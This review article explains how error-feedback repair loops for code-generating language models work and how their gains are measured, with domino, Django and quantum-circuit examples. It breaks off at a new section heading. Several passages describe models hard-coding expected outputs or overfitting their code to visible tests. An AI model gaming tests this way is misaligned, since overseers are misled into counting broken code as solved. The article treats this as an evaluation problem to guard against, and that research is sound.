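# Feeding Execution Errors Back to Code-Generating Language Models: How the Repair Loop Works and What It Gains

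## How the repair loop works and how its gains are counted

A code-generating language model takes a description of a task, usually a few sentences with an example or two, and writes a program for it. A computer can check that program by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems that uses this kind of check. Each problem has several unit tests, which call the function on a known input and compare its answer with the right one. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. Earlier benchmarks often compared the program's text with a reference solution, which penalises the many correct programs that are written differently.

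A failed check also produces information, such as an error message, a line number or a wrong value. In a repair loop, software adds that information to the model's next prompt, usually with the failed program, and asks for a corrected version. Verma (2026) notes in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that such loops are now a standard part of coding agents. Their benefit is hard to measure because a model with five attempts will usually solve more tasks than a model with one, even if it never receives an error message. A rise in solved tasks therefore does not by itself show that the feedback helped.

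### The loop step by step

Stripped of detail, the loop looks like this:

```
prompt = task description
repeat up to K times:
    program = model(prompt)
    report  = executor(program)
    if report shows no failure: stop
    message = feedback text built from report
    prompt  = task description + program + message
```

One pass through the body is a round, and the first attempt is round one. The executor is whatever runs or checks the program and reports back: an interpreter, a compiler, a simulator, a solver or a test suite. The feedback message is the text that goes into the next prompt, and a new attempt made with the failed program and its message in view is a repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the same thing in one line, c_i = M(p, c_{i−1}, e_{i−1}): the model M produces program c_i from the problem p, the previous program and the previous error. (Arimbur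 counts from zero, so the "fourth repair round" there is round five here.)

Models often wrap their code in explanations and formatting, so a script first has to extract the program from the reply. If the script does this incorrectly, the first attempt fails for a reason unrelated to programming, and a later round may be credited with fixing it. The program then runs under a time limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from damaging the host machine. Arimbur allows 15 seconds per test case.

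The failure is then classified. A runtime error is a crash during execution, for which the interpreter usually gives a message and a line number. A wrong output is an incorrect result from a program that runs to the end. A constraint violation breaks a stated limit, such as running time or memory. Some programs never start because the text is not valid code. Arimbur sorts failures by the type of Python exception, while Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, use the verdicts of LeetCode, a website of programming problems: compile error, runtime error, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, and memory limit exceeded.

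The loop stops when the executor finds no failure or when the rounds run out. The first condition depends on the executor being able to check whether a program is correct, which is not always possible. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early and influential version of the loop, included database queries without tests. For these, the model had to explain its query, compare the explanation with the question and decide for itself whether to stop.

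### One failure in full

*LEDEX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to debug, illustrates the loop with a function called `count_ways`, which should count the ways to fill a 3 × n board with 2 × 1 dominoes. The prompt gives two examples, 3 ways for n = 2 and 153 ways for n = 8. The model's first program returns 1 for n = 0 and n = 1, 3 for n = 2, and the sum of the two previous values for any larger n.

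| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Correct count | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 153 |

The two examples serve as tests. The program passes the first, though only because the number 3 stands in its code as a special case, and fails the second. The next prompt therefore contains the task, the failed program and this error:

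`AssertionError: assert count_ways(8) == 153, but was 47`

The model is then asked to fix the function. In a second version of the prompt, it is asked to explain why the code is wrong before fixing it.

This feedback includes only the wrong value and the right one. It has no line number, because no line crashed, and it gives no hint of the cause. Adding the two previous values is the correct rule for a board two squares high, but it doesn't work for a board three squares high, whatever the starting values.

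The right rule takes a little reasoning. If n is odd, the board has an odd number of squares and dominoes cannot cover it, so the count is zero. If n is even, look for the first place where a vertical line can cross the whole board without cutting a domino. When that line comes after two columns, the left part has 3 possible fillings. When it comes after four, six or more columns, the dominoes to its left must interlock, and exactly 2 fillings do so. Hence

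f(n) = 3f(n−2) + 2f(n−4) + 2f(n−6) + … + 2f(0).

Writing out the same equation for f(n−2) and subtracting it leaves

f(n) = 4f(n−2) − f(n−4), with f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 3.

This gives 11 for n = 4, then 4 × 11 − 3 = 41 for n = 6, and 4 × 41 − 11 = 153 for n = 8. A correct second-round program could be as short as this:

```
def count_ways(n):
    if n % 2:
        return 0
    a, b = 1, 3
    for _ in range(n // 2):
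        a, b = b, 4*b - a
    return a
```

The revised program keeps almost nothing of the first. This matters because the prompt for round two includes the first program, and models tend to make small edits to a program they are shown instead of trying another approach, a tendency known as anchoring.

Some failures are easier to repair. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, a function for the surface area of a sphere crashes with the message that the name `math` is not defined. The formula is correct, and adding the line `import math` fixes the program. The error message nearly contains that fix. Both examples count as one failed task and one round of feedback, even though the repairs differ greatly in difficulty.

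### What builders of a loop have to choose

The simplest feedback message is the raw error text, which Arimbur uses. Zhang and Kothari instead wrote a template for each kind of failure. Their message for a wrong answer contains the test case, the expected output and the actual output. Their message for a program that ran too long contains no measurements, only an instruction to improve the algorithm's time complexity. The same instruction could also go in the first prompt, before anything has failed, and Zhang and Kothari tried this in a separate experiment.

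A single crash can produce pages of text, so some systems limit the length of the feedback. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) limits its coding feedback to 2,000 characters and at most three levels of the chain of function calls that led to the crash. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes up to two failed tests and cuts every field at 300 characters. It also tests telling the model only that its attempt failed. In some versions of Self-Debugging, the model adds its own material, such as a line-by-line trace of what the program does. It writes this trace without seeing the program's actual intermediate values, so the trace can contain mistakes that an executor would not make.

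The next prompt may include only the latest attempt, as in Arimbur's formula, or every attempt so far with its message, as in Zhang and Kothari's experiments. A model that sees only the latest attempt can return in round four to an idea that already failed in round two. Including the full history helps prevent this but makes the prompt longer. By round ten the prompt contains nine failed programs, and the total text the model reads across all rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Yen and colleagues also test a compromise, in which a summary replaces the earlier attempts.

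Finally, loops differ in who decides when the program runs. In those described so far, a fixed script runs it after every attempt, up to a set limit: three attempts in the main experiments of *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), five for Arimbur, and ten for Zhang and Kothari. An agent decides for itself, and can run a test, open a file, run half the program, or submit without running anything. This is closer to how people use coding models now, but it makes the loop's gains harder to measure. Yen and colleagues point out that success in such a setting depends jointly on planning, tool use, state tracking and use of feedback. It also becomes unclear what counts as one attempt.

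### Three ways of counting

The standard measure for independent attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Every attempt starts from the same original prompt, and no attempt has any connection to the others. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs per task and see whether one passes, but that gives noisy numbers. Chen and colleagues, in the HumanEval paper, instead draw a larger number n of programs for each task (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

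pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct program. With 10 programs of which 4 are correct, and k = 2, it is 15/45, so pass@2 is about 67%.

Estimating pass@k as 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the observed share of correct programs, gives a biased result that is too low on average. The observed share varies around its true value, and because (1−p)^k is a curve rather than a straight line, the errors do not cancel. For example, if one of a model's five attempts succeeds, the formula puts pass@5 at 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, even though those five attempts did contain a correct program.

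For a loop with feedback, the corresponding measure is the sequential success rate, the share of tasks solved within k attempts when feedback follows each failure. Zhang and Kothari call it ISR@k, and Yen and colleagues call it Seq@K. Other papers use more confusing names, such as Arimbur's "cumulative pass@1" and the "pass@1" that Verma reports after up to eight retries. The formula with C(n, k) does not apply here because each attempt depends on the ones before it, so the attempts cannot be reordered. Researchers have to run the whole loop, and run it several times if they want an average. A single ten-round run does give the rate for every smaller k, since it records when each task was first solved. A sequential success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the whole set-up, because the same model may score differently on the same tasks with another feedback message or another way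 of keeping the history.

The repair gain is the percentage of tasks solved by the end of the loop minus the percentage solved in the first round. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in round one and 75 by round five, the repair gain is 15 percentage points. Some papers instead report the share of first-round failures that were repaired, here 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, which is a larger figure for the same result. A model that starts at 95% cannot gain more than 5 points however well it uses feedback, so a large repair gain may reflect a poor first attempt more than skill at debugging.

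### Why a single attempt is the wrong baseline

The repair gain compares several attempts with one, which can hide differences in how a model reached its score. For example, a model could solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks on its first attempt for two very different reasons.

Blind retries are new attempts made from the original prompt alone, without the failed program or its errors. If every task has a 40% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so five attempts solve about 92% of the tasks. If the model instead always solves the same 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it still solves only 40% however many times it retries.

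Suppose a repair loop raises a model's score from 40% to 70% in five attempts. A paper would report a repair gain of 30 points, whatever the model could have scored by retrying without feedback. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on every attempt, five blind attempts would bring it to about 92%, so the repair loop ends 22 points lower than blind retrying. If the model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest without feedback, blind retrying adds nothing and all 30 points come from the feedback. The first-attempt score is 40% in both cases. With that score, five blind attempts can reach anywhere from 40% to 92%, depending on how the chances of success are spread over the tasks.

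Real benchmarks fall in between. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their 12-billion-parameter model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving per attempt. With five attempts and no error feedback, the model would almost certainly solve the first, and would have about a 61% chance of solving the second and a 2.5% chance of solving the third. The gain from retrying alone therefore has to be measured on each benchmark, with the same model and number of attempts as the repair loop.

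The share of failures repaired has the same problem. In the first of the two cases above, simply retrying the tasks that failed in round one will "repair" 40% of them.

A comparison between repair and blind retries can be distorted by temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always picks the likeliest word, so a blind retry returns the same program and can't help. A repair still can, because its prompt has changed. Verma ran into this problem before the main experiment and let all retries sample at temperature 0.8, with only the shared first attempt greedy. Using different temperatures for repair and blind retries is also a problem. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a comparison in which repair decoded greedily while the blind retries ran at 0.8, so the two arms differed in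 temperature as well as feedback.

Giving each method the same number of attempts also doesn't equalize compute, because a repair prompt is longer than the original. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) limits each method to the same amount of generated text, but acknowledges that the amount of text the model reads still differs.

Blind retries measure the gain from another attempt, but not which part of a repair prompt helps. To test that, some researchers use placebos, as in medical trials. Verma's placebo prompt contains the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong. Gehring and colleagues substitute error messages from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. In experiments with simulated robots, Aphale and Singh (2026, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*) use feedback from other episodes, and also fixed advice about the task that does not depend on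 any failure. If a loop does as well with these substitutes as with its own error reports, the content of the reports did not cause the gain.

### Tests for feedback and tests for the score

The message in the domino example reveals that `count_ways(8)` should return 153. A model could pass both tests by adding one line to its failed program that returns 153 when n is 8. The loop would stop and the task would count as solved, even though the function would still wrongly return 7 for n = 4.

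Hidden tests guard against this. They are used only for the final score, and their contents never enter the prompt. For `count_ways`, a hidden test might check n = 10, where the correct count is 571, or n = 3, where it is zero. The n = 3 test would also catch an unintentional error, such as a program that has the right rule for even n but was never checked on odd n and gets it wrong.

Gehring and colleagues separate the tests to prevent this kind of copying and to save time, since a full test suite can take long to run and a few public tests give the loop enough feedback. Papers divide the tests in different ways. In the Self-Debugging experiments on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, the prompt shows one test and two stay hidden. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* splits the tests of each contest problem in half at random. Arimbur and Verma draw feedback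 from the same tests that decide the score, which makes their loops simpler but makes leaks possible. Telling a model not to cheat is a weak substitute for hiding tests. Yen and colleagues end their detailed feedback with a request not to hard-code the cases, but *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models adapt their code to visible tests even when told not to.

Most of the damage is less blatant than a hard-coded answer. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses the term test overfitting for code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, and gives an example from the web framework Django. According to a bug report, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of JSON's double quotes. A model wrote a test from the report, using one small piece of data, and revised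 its fix until the test passed. The revised code converts the data to JSON and, if the conversion fails, displays a placeholder for an empty value. One hidden test case contains data that JSON cannot represent and passes only if the page displays that data in its original form. The revised code fails this case because it displays the placeholder.

Using separate tests for feedback and scoring also affects how to compare repair fairly with blind retries. The loop submits the first program that passes the feedback tests, even if that program is wrong. Pass@k is more generous because it counts a task as solved if any of the k programs is correct, even if there was no way to know which one to submit. Gehring and colleagues therefore report n@k, which allows the model k attempts but only n submissions, with each round of a loop counting as one attempt. For a fair comparison, blind retries should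 also stop at the first program that passes the feedback tests, and that program should be scored on the hidden tests.

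## Quantum circuits checked by a simulator

Quantum programs are hard for a repair loop because many of them run without crashing but compute the wrong thing. The program is ordinary Python that calls a library such as IBM's Qiskit to build a circuit, which then runs on a simulator or a quantum computer. If the circuit runs but is wrong, the model gets only the feedback that the loop's builders chose to provide.

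A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers. A measurement returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Gates change the amplitudes. For example, the X gate swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and a controlled gate acts on one qubit only where another qubit is 1. A circuit is a sequence of gates, and its depth is the number of steps it needs when gates on different qubits can run at the same time. Depth matters because each step on a real machine adds noise. The state vector lists the amplitudes of all possible outcomes. Two qubits have four outcomes (|00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩), and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A simulator can compute the whole vector, while a real machine returns only one measured outcome per run.

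### The QCoder evaluator

*QCoder Benchmark* (Mikuriya, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) uses 58 problems from QCoder, a website that teaches quantum programming and runs contests. The model receives the problem, its constraints and a template for a function that returns a circuit. The evaluator then runs four checks in order and stops if the code crashes during the first.

| Check | Reason for failure | Message to the model |
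|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The Python code crashes | "The occurring error is:" and the error text |
| Gates | The circuit uses a gate that the hardware does not support | "An unauthorized quantum gate has been used. Try again." |
| Depth | The circuit is deeper than the problem allows | "The circuit depth exceeded the given constraint", with a request to improve efficiency |
| Output state | The final state differs from the reference | "This is wrong. Try again." |

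Another message is for programs that import a forbidden Python module. Each new prompt contains the original problem, the failed code and the message.

Only the runtime message includes any detail. The gate message doesn't name the gate, and the depth message doesn't give the measured depth. The message for a wrong output includes nothing from the state vector, although the simulator has just computed it in full and a more detailed message would have been easy to write.

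The output check can also be very strict. One problem asks for a program that turns |0⟩ into i|1⟩ and specifies that the factor i matters. A Y gate passes because it produces i|1⟩, but an X gate fails because it produces |1⟩, even though no measurement could distinguish the two states.

The table below gives the results for first attempts, in percent. The human row averages about 30 contest submissions per problem.

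| | Correct | Wrong output | Runtime error | Too deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65.52 | 18.97 | 0.00 | 1.72 |
| Human average | 39.98 | 24.69 | 27.40 | 10.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.97 | 53.45 | 17.24 | 5.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.34 | 31.03 | 36.21 | 12.06 |

Code written by OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, never crashed. Its most common failure was a wrong output, for which the feedback is least detailed. The table has no column for forbidden gates, and the o3 row leaves eight of the 58 problems unaccounted for. These are probably gate violations, but the categories may overlap, since the human row adds up to 102%.

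Mikuriya and colleagues also saw many crashes from missing imports such as `import math`, which they describe as a lapse in basic coding hygiene. But their prompt told the models to write only the function body and to add no imports, so some of these crashes may come from following the prompt. In those cases, a repair that adds the import makes up for a flaw in the prompt more than it fixes a programming mistake.

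The researchers ran the loop for up to 15 rounds. Every model they plotted gained the most from the first repair and less from later rounds. The curve for o3 dips slightly between rounds three and four, then jumps between four and five. The success rate can't fall within a single run, because a solved problem stays solved, so the dip suggests that the researchers ran the loop afresh for each limit on the number of rounds. Some of the movement would then be noise, and a single problem changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

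Mikuriya and colleagues report two different scores for o3. The paper's abstract and the project's web page give "up to 78%", while the paper's introduction and tables give 65.52%. The higher score most likely includes problems solved after refinement, though the paper doesn't confirm this. Solving 45 of the 58 problems would give 77.6%, and o3 solved 38 at first, so refinement would have added seven. If so, the abstract compares o3 after repair with a human average taken before any refinement. The experiment also has no blind retries, so it can't show how many of those seven problems o3 would have solved on a second attempt without feedback.

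### One problem in three rounds

Problem QPC001-A4 asks for a two-qubit circuit that turns |00⟩ into

a₀|00⟩ + a₁|10⟩ + a₂|01⟩,

where the left digit belongs to qubit 0 and the amplitudes can be anything except zero. In other words, every outcome except |11⟩ must be possible. Mikuriya and colleagues print three attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1.

In round one, the model called `initialize()`, a Qiskit method that takes a list of amplitudes and finds the gates automatically. The evaluator rejected it as an unauthorized gate. The problem as printed doesn't list the allowed gates, so the error message probably gave the model new information.

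In round two, the model built the state from two rotations. The rotation RY(θ) turns |0⟩ into cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩. The model aimed for three equal amplitudes of √(1/3) and chose θ so that sin(θ/2) = √(1/3). Applied to qubit 0, this gives

√(2/3)|00⟩ + √(1/3)|10⟩.

The second rotation, by 90 degrees, acts on qubit 1 where qubit 0 is 1. It therefore leaves |00⟩ alone and splits |10⟩ evenly:

√(2/3)|00⟩ + √(1/6)|10⟩ + √(1/6)|11⟩.

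The program ran and used only allowed gates, but its state contains |11⟩ where the problem requires |01⟩. The rotation split the wrong part of the state. To produce |01⟩, it has to act on |00⟩, where qubit 0 is 0.

The model's third program does this. A controlled gate acts where its control is 1, so the program applies an X gate to qubit 0 before the rotation and another after it:

| Step | State |
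|---|---|
| First rotation | √(2/3)\|00⟩ + √(1/3)\|10⟩ |
| X on qubit 0 | √(2/3)\|10⟩ + √(1/3)\|00⟩ |
| Controlled rotation | √(1/3)\|10⟩ + √(1/3)\|11⟩ + √(1/3)\|00⟩ |
| X on qubit 0 | √(1/3)\|00⟩ + √(1/3)\|01⟩ + √(1/3)\|10⟩ |

The model also rewrote the formulas for both angles, but the new formulas give the same angles as before, so the two X gates are the whole repair. A single controlled X, with qubit 1 as the control, would have been enough, because it turns |11⟩ into |01⟩. The amplitudes would have been unequal, but the problem permits that, and the reference solution also ends with this controlled X.

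Unlike in the domino example, a small edit to the failed program was the right fix here. The message "This is wrong. Try again." contributed little, since it contained no information about where the fault was. The model had to find the faulty control by rereading its code or working the problem out again.

### Repair next to five independent attempts

*QuanBench+* (Slim, Hamieh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both repair and independent attempts on the same tasks, which QCoder does not. It has 42 tasks, each with versions for Qiskit, Google's Cirq and the PennyLane library. The model must write a quantum algorithm in 31 tasks, prepare a state in six, and break an operation into simpler gates in five.

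Their evaluator compares measurement probabilities and ignores the state vector, so it would treat |1⟩ and i|1⟩ as equal. For tasks with random outcomes, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of outcome x under the reference circuit and Q(x) its probability under the model's. D is zero when the two agree, and the evaluator accepts anything below 0.05. Slim and colleagues set this limit by running the reference circuits 1,000 times each, since even a correct circuit gives slightly different counts every time. In 99.7% of those runs D stayed below 0.048. The limit is fairly loose for simple tasks. With natural logarithms, a circuit that returned 0 in 65% of runs would pass where the right answer is 50%.

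After a failure, the model gets up to five repair attempts, each with the original prompt. If the code crashed, the model also receives the exception trace. If the answer was wrong, it receives the failed function but no information about the output.

After repair, the best score across 12 models rose from 59.5% to 83.3% in Qiskit, from 54.8% to 76.2% in Cirq and from 42.9% to 66.7% in PennyLane. In Qiskit, Gemini 3 Pro had the best first-attempt score, and GPT-5.1 had the best score after repair, up from 57.1%.

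The paper's appendix also gives pass@5 for every model. The table below compares it with the repair results for some of them and includes averages over all 12 models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model and library | First attempt | Up to five repairs | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Qiskit | 57.1 | 83.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Cirq | 54.8 | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, PennyLane | 40.5 | 66.7 | 40.5 |
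| Kimi K2 Thinking, PennyLane | 26.2 | 38.1 | 52.4 |
| Average, Qiskit | 43.5 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| Average, Cirq | 34.9 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Average, PennyLane | 27.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |

Across all three libraries, repair raised the average from 35.4% to 53.4%. Five independent attempts without feedback (pass@5) raised it to 49.7%, about four fifths of the gain from repair. The repair loop allows six attempts, one more than pass@5, because it permits five repairs after the first attempt. Repair scored higher in 25 of the 36 pairings of model and library, pass@5 scored higher in ten, and one was a tie.

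The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. For Gemini 3 Pro in PennyLane, five independent attempts solved no more tasks than one did, while repair added 26 points. This model seems to solve and fail the same tasks each time, so only feedback helped. Kimi K2 Thinking did much better with fresh attempts than with repair, which may reflect anchoring, though nobody tested that explanation.

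The comparison is rough. Slim and colleagues drew the independent attempts at temperature 0.8 and each model's first attempt greedily, and they don't give a temperature for the repairs. DeepSeek-Chat scored lower in Qiskit after repair (42.9%) than before it (45.2%). That can't happen if the loop continues from the same first attempt, so the two figures must come from separate runs. Each task counts for 2.4 points, so the drop is a single task.

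Repair also changed the mix of errors. Slim and colleagues counted 977 failures before repair and 665 after it. (Their table of scores implies about 704 after repair, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Calls to methods or gates that don't exist fell from about 115 (11.8% of failures) to about 25 (3.8%), and syntax errors fell from about 46 to 10. Wrong answers fell much less, from about 456 to 355, and made up over half of the remaining failures. An exception trace often names the faulty call, so a steep drop in crashes is what we would expect if the feedback helped. The smaller drop in wrong answers could easily come from the extra attempts, since in those cases the model was told only that it had failed.

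### Facts that the model lacks

An error trace doesn't always contain the information needed to fix a program. Henderson, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Quantum Computers with Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, for a circuit that entangles two qubits, repeating the request in five separate chats. All five programs written for a simulator were correct on the first try. When the request was for IBM's hardware, the circuit was again correct, but none of the 11 programs ran because they all connected to the machine with the same obsolete call.

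After each crash, the researchers sent back the last line of the error message. ChatGPT made small changes, such as printing the machine's properties or raising an error if no machine was found, but kept the call. Twelve programs for a second task, quantum teleportation, failed in the same way. Henderson and colleagues think the error message was too generic. IBM had overhauled Qiskit only months earlier, so GPT-4's training data probably contained little code with the new call, and retries without the error message were unlikely to produce it either.

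A more specific message did help once. While writing a program for a light-based machine from the company Xanadu, ChatGPT received an error message indicating that it couldn't use the parts it had selected. It produced a working program two rounds later, the only success in five chats.

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Quantum Code Generation with Multi-Agent Optimization and Quantum Error Correction*, had the same problem with a small model they had fine-tuned on recent Qiskit code. Three passes with the error trace raised its score only from 28% to 34%, and most of the remaining errors were wrong imports or deprecated code. Supplying the missing facts during the loop may help. The system in *An LLM System for Autonomous Variational Quantum Circuit Design* (2026) looks up the documentation for each PennyLane class the generated program uses, and lets the model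 search the web while it corrects errors, for up to three retries.

Another option is to put the facts in the first prompt. Ho and Li tested this in *A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution* (September 2026), using four models and three tasks: calculating the energy of a hydrogen molecule, solving a graph problem and sorting pictures of clothing. Half of the 240 trials included a protocol, a structured file that lists the permitted settings and general requirements for each kind of circuit but contains no circuits or answers. All trials used the same evaluator and allowed up to five submissions.

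| | Without protocol | With protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First submission accepted | 0% | 33.3–60.0%, depending on the model |
| Accepted within five submissions | 80.0% | 99.2% |
| Average number of repairs | 2.56 | 0.75 |

Without the protocol, the loop has an unusually large repair gain of 80 points, but the error messages mainly helped the models correct the format of their submissions. Of the 120 first submissions, 87 used an application name that the evaluator didn't support, and 81 gave the problem description in the wrong data type. With the protocol, the repair gain is smaller but the final result is better.

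A similar effect may explain the large gain in *QBugLM*. Pham, Nguyen and Usman (2026) inserted single bugs into small circuits and asked two models to fix them. One retry raised the success rate from below 25% to above 80%. On one circuit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never fixed a duplicated gate on the first attempt but always fixed it within two retries. Removing a duplicate is easy, so the model probably lacked some information at first, possibly the checker's rule that the repaired circuit must have exactly as many gates as the original circuit.

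Passing the evaluator in Ho and Li's experiment didn't guarantee a sensible program either. For the clothing pictures, the circuit should turn each picture into a quantum state so that a classifier can compare the states. One model's program passed every check in all ten trials with the protocol, yet it turned every picture into physically the same state. Every entry in the table of similarities was therefore one, so no classifier could use it to tell a coat from a shirt. Because the program had passed, there was no error to feed back to the model. Ho and Li found the fault in a separate review afterwards.

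### Results with later models

In *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation*, Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on Qiskit HumanEval, a set of 151 short tasks with unit tests. Their loop also adds retrieved Qiskit documentation to the prompt, so the fair baseline is a single attempt with that documentation.

| | Prompt only | With documentation | One repair | Up to five repairs |
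|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| o3 | 53.6 | 57.0 | 69.5 | 79.5 |

Documentation alone made little difference and lowered some models' scores. The first repair raised scores more than the next four combined, as in QCoder and QuanBench+. Novo and colleagues didn't run blind retries or equalize computing budgets. Their loop also returns failed assertions from the same tests that decide the score.

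By October 2026 the best models hardly needed a repair loop for these tasks. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 98.7% on a single attempt, leaving 1.3 points for repair to gain. The same model scored 63.8% on a harder version of the benchmark. On the benchmarks scored by execution, the strongest models gained at most about six points from making five independent attempts instead of one. They mostly fail the same tasks each time, which leaves more room for good feedback to help.

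Seefried and colleagues also report QCoder scores of 43.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 32.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These aren't comparable with o3's 65.52% because they come from a version of QCoder that has 67 tasks and uses another language model, instead of a simulator, to judge the programs.

Harder scientific problems show where repair stalls. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, asked five models for programs that compute a number, such as the energy of a molecule, and compared it with the result of a conventional solver. The loop ran for up to ten rounds. These are the average success rates in percent:

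| Problem | Round 1 | By round 5 | By round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCut (dividing a graph) | 25.3 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Ising model (interacting spins) | 29.5 | 78.5 | 88.0 |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Schwinger model (particle physics) | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Fermi–Hubbard model (electrons in a solid) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

In half of the runs, the feedback also included the correct number, but this made no significant difference. The models evidently didn't often just print that number, since doing so would have sharply raised success on the hardest problems. Having the correct number also didn't help them find the error.

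The causes of the remaining failures differed between language models. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five, mostly failed by producing wrong numbers or, on the Fermi–Hubbard model, by timing out. DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly failed because it kept surrounding its code with explanations, although the prompt forbade them. On the hydrogen molecule, 793 of its 800 possible attempts failed, over 90% of them because such explanations made the code invalid.

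All of these loops rely on the executor being right, but Seefried and colleagues found cases where it was wrong. In the evaluator for QuanBench, the benchmark from which Slim and colleagues took their tasks, some unit tests never ran and some valid programs failed because of imports in the reference code. The audit didn't cover QuanBench+. In a new benchmark that Seefried and colleagues built, the evaluator checked quantities that the prompts didn't require. When they removed those checks, GPT-6 Astra's score on one topic rose from 0% to 94.1% with the same programs. A repair loop using the original checks would have sent nearly all of those programs back for correction, even though they already met the prompts' requirements.

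## Short Python functions with error messages returned

A failed Python test usually shows the model an input and the answer the function should have returned, which is more information than the QCoder evaluator's "This is wrong. Try again." Short Python functions also need no specialised library, so the model rarely lacks knowledge of the tools it is using. Both conditions make repair easier, and the gains on HumanEval and MBPP, the two standard collections of such functions, look large.

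### Four kinds of feedback in Self-Debugging

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback in their Self-Debugging paper, posted in 2023 and published in 2024. In one example that illustrates them, the model had to translate a C++ function into Python. The function counts the zeros at the end of n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) by dividing n by 5, 25, 125 and so on, and adding the results. C++ drops the fractional part when it divides whole numbers, but Python's `/` operator keeps it, so for n = 9 the translation returned 1.8 instead of 1.

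| Kind of feedback | What it contains in this example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The Python program does not do the same thing as the C++ program |
| Test result | The failed test for n = 9, with the expected value 1 and the actual value 1.8 |
| Test result and explanation | The same, plus the model's own line-by-line description of both programs |
| Test result and trace | The same test result, plus the model's own account of what happens at each step when n is 9 |

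The repair adds a single character, turning `/` into `//`, which drops the remainder.

On MBPP, where two of each problem's three tests stayed hidden, the loop allowed up to ten repairs, all at temperature zero. These are the first-attempt scores in percent and the repair gains in points:

| Model | First attempt | Verdict | Test result | With explanation | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 61.4 | +6.8 | +8.0 | +8.4 | +9.4 |
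| GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | +3.2 | +4.6 | +6.6 | +5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 72.8 | +6.0 | +7.8 | +7.6 | +7.4 |
| StarCoder | 47.2 | +3.4 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +6.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the verdict alone, which contains no information about the error. Adding the test result gives another 1.2 to 1.8 points. Explanations and traces help some models and slightly hurt GPT-4. A difference of 0.4 points is only two of the 500 problems. The test result matters more in translation, where GPT-4 gains 3.6 points with the verdict alone, 11.5 with the test result, and 13.1 with both the test result and an explanation.

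The model still relies on the executor to find out which programs failed. Chen and colleagues repeated the MBPP experiment without running any code, so the model had to judge its own programs. With the simplest feedback, Codex's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.6%, whereas it had risen to 68.2% with the executor's verdicts. GPT-3.5 gained only 0.6 points, apparently because it was too confident in its first programs. Much of the executor's value in this experiment therefore came from showing the model which programs were already correct and didn't need changing.

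Chen and colleagues also gave each model one fresh attempt at the problems it had failed. This raised the MBPP scores by 2.8 to 5.0 points, mostly less than repair did, and they concluded that repair was more effective. However, GPT-3.5 gained slightly more from the fresh attempt than from repair with test results. The models also got only one fresh attempt but up to ten repairs, though most successful repairs took three or fewer. The fresh attempt had an advantage as well, because the researchers used all three tests to decide whether it was needed.

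### Seven later models

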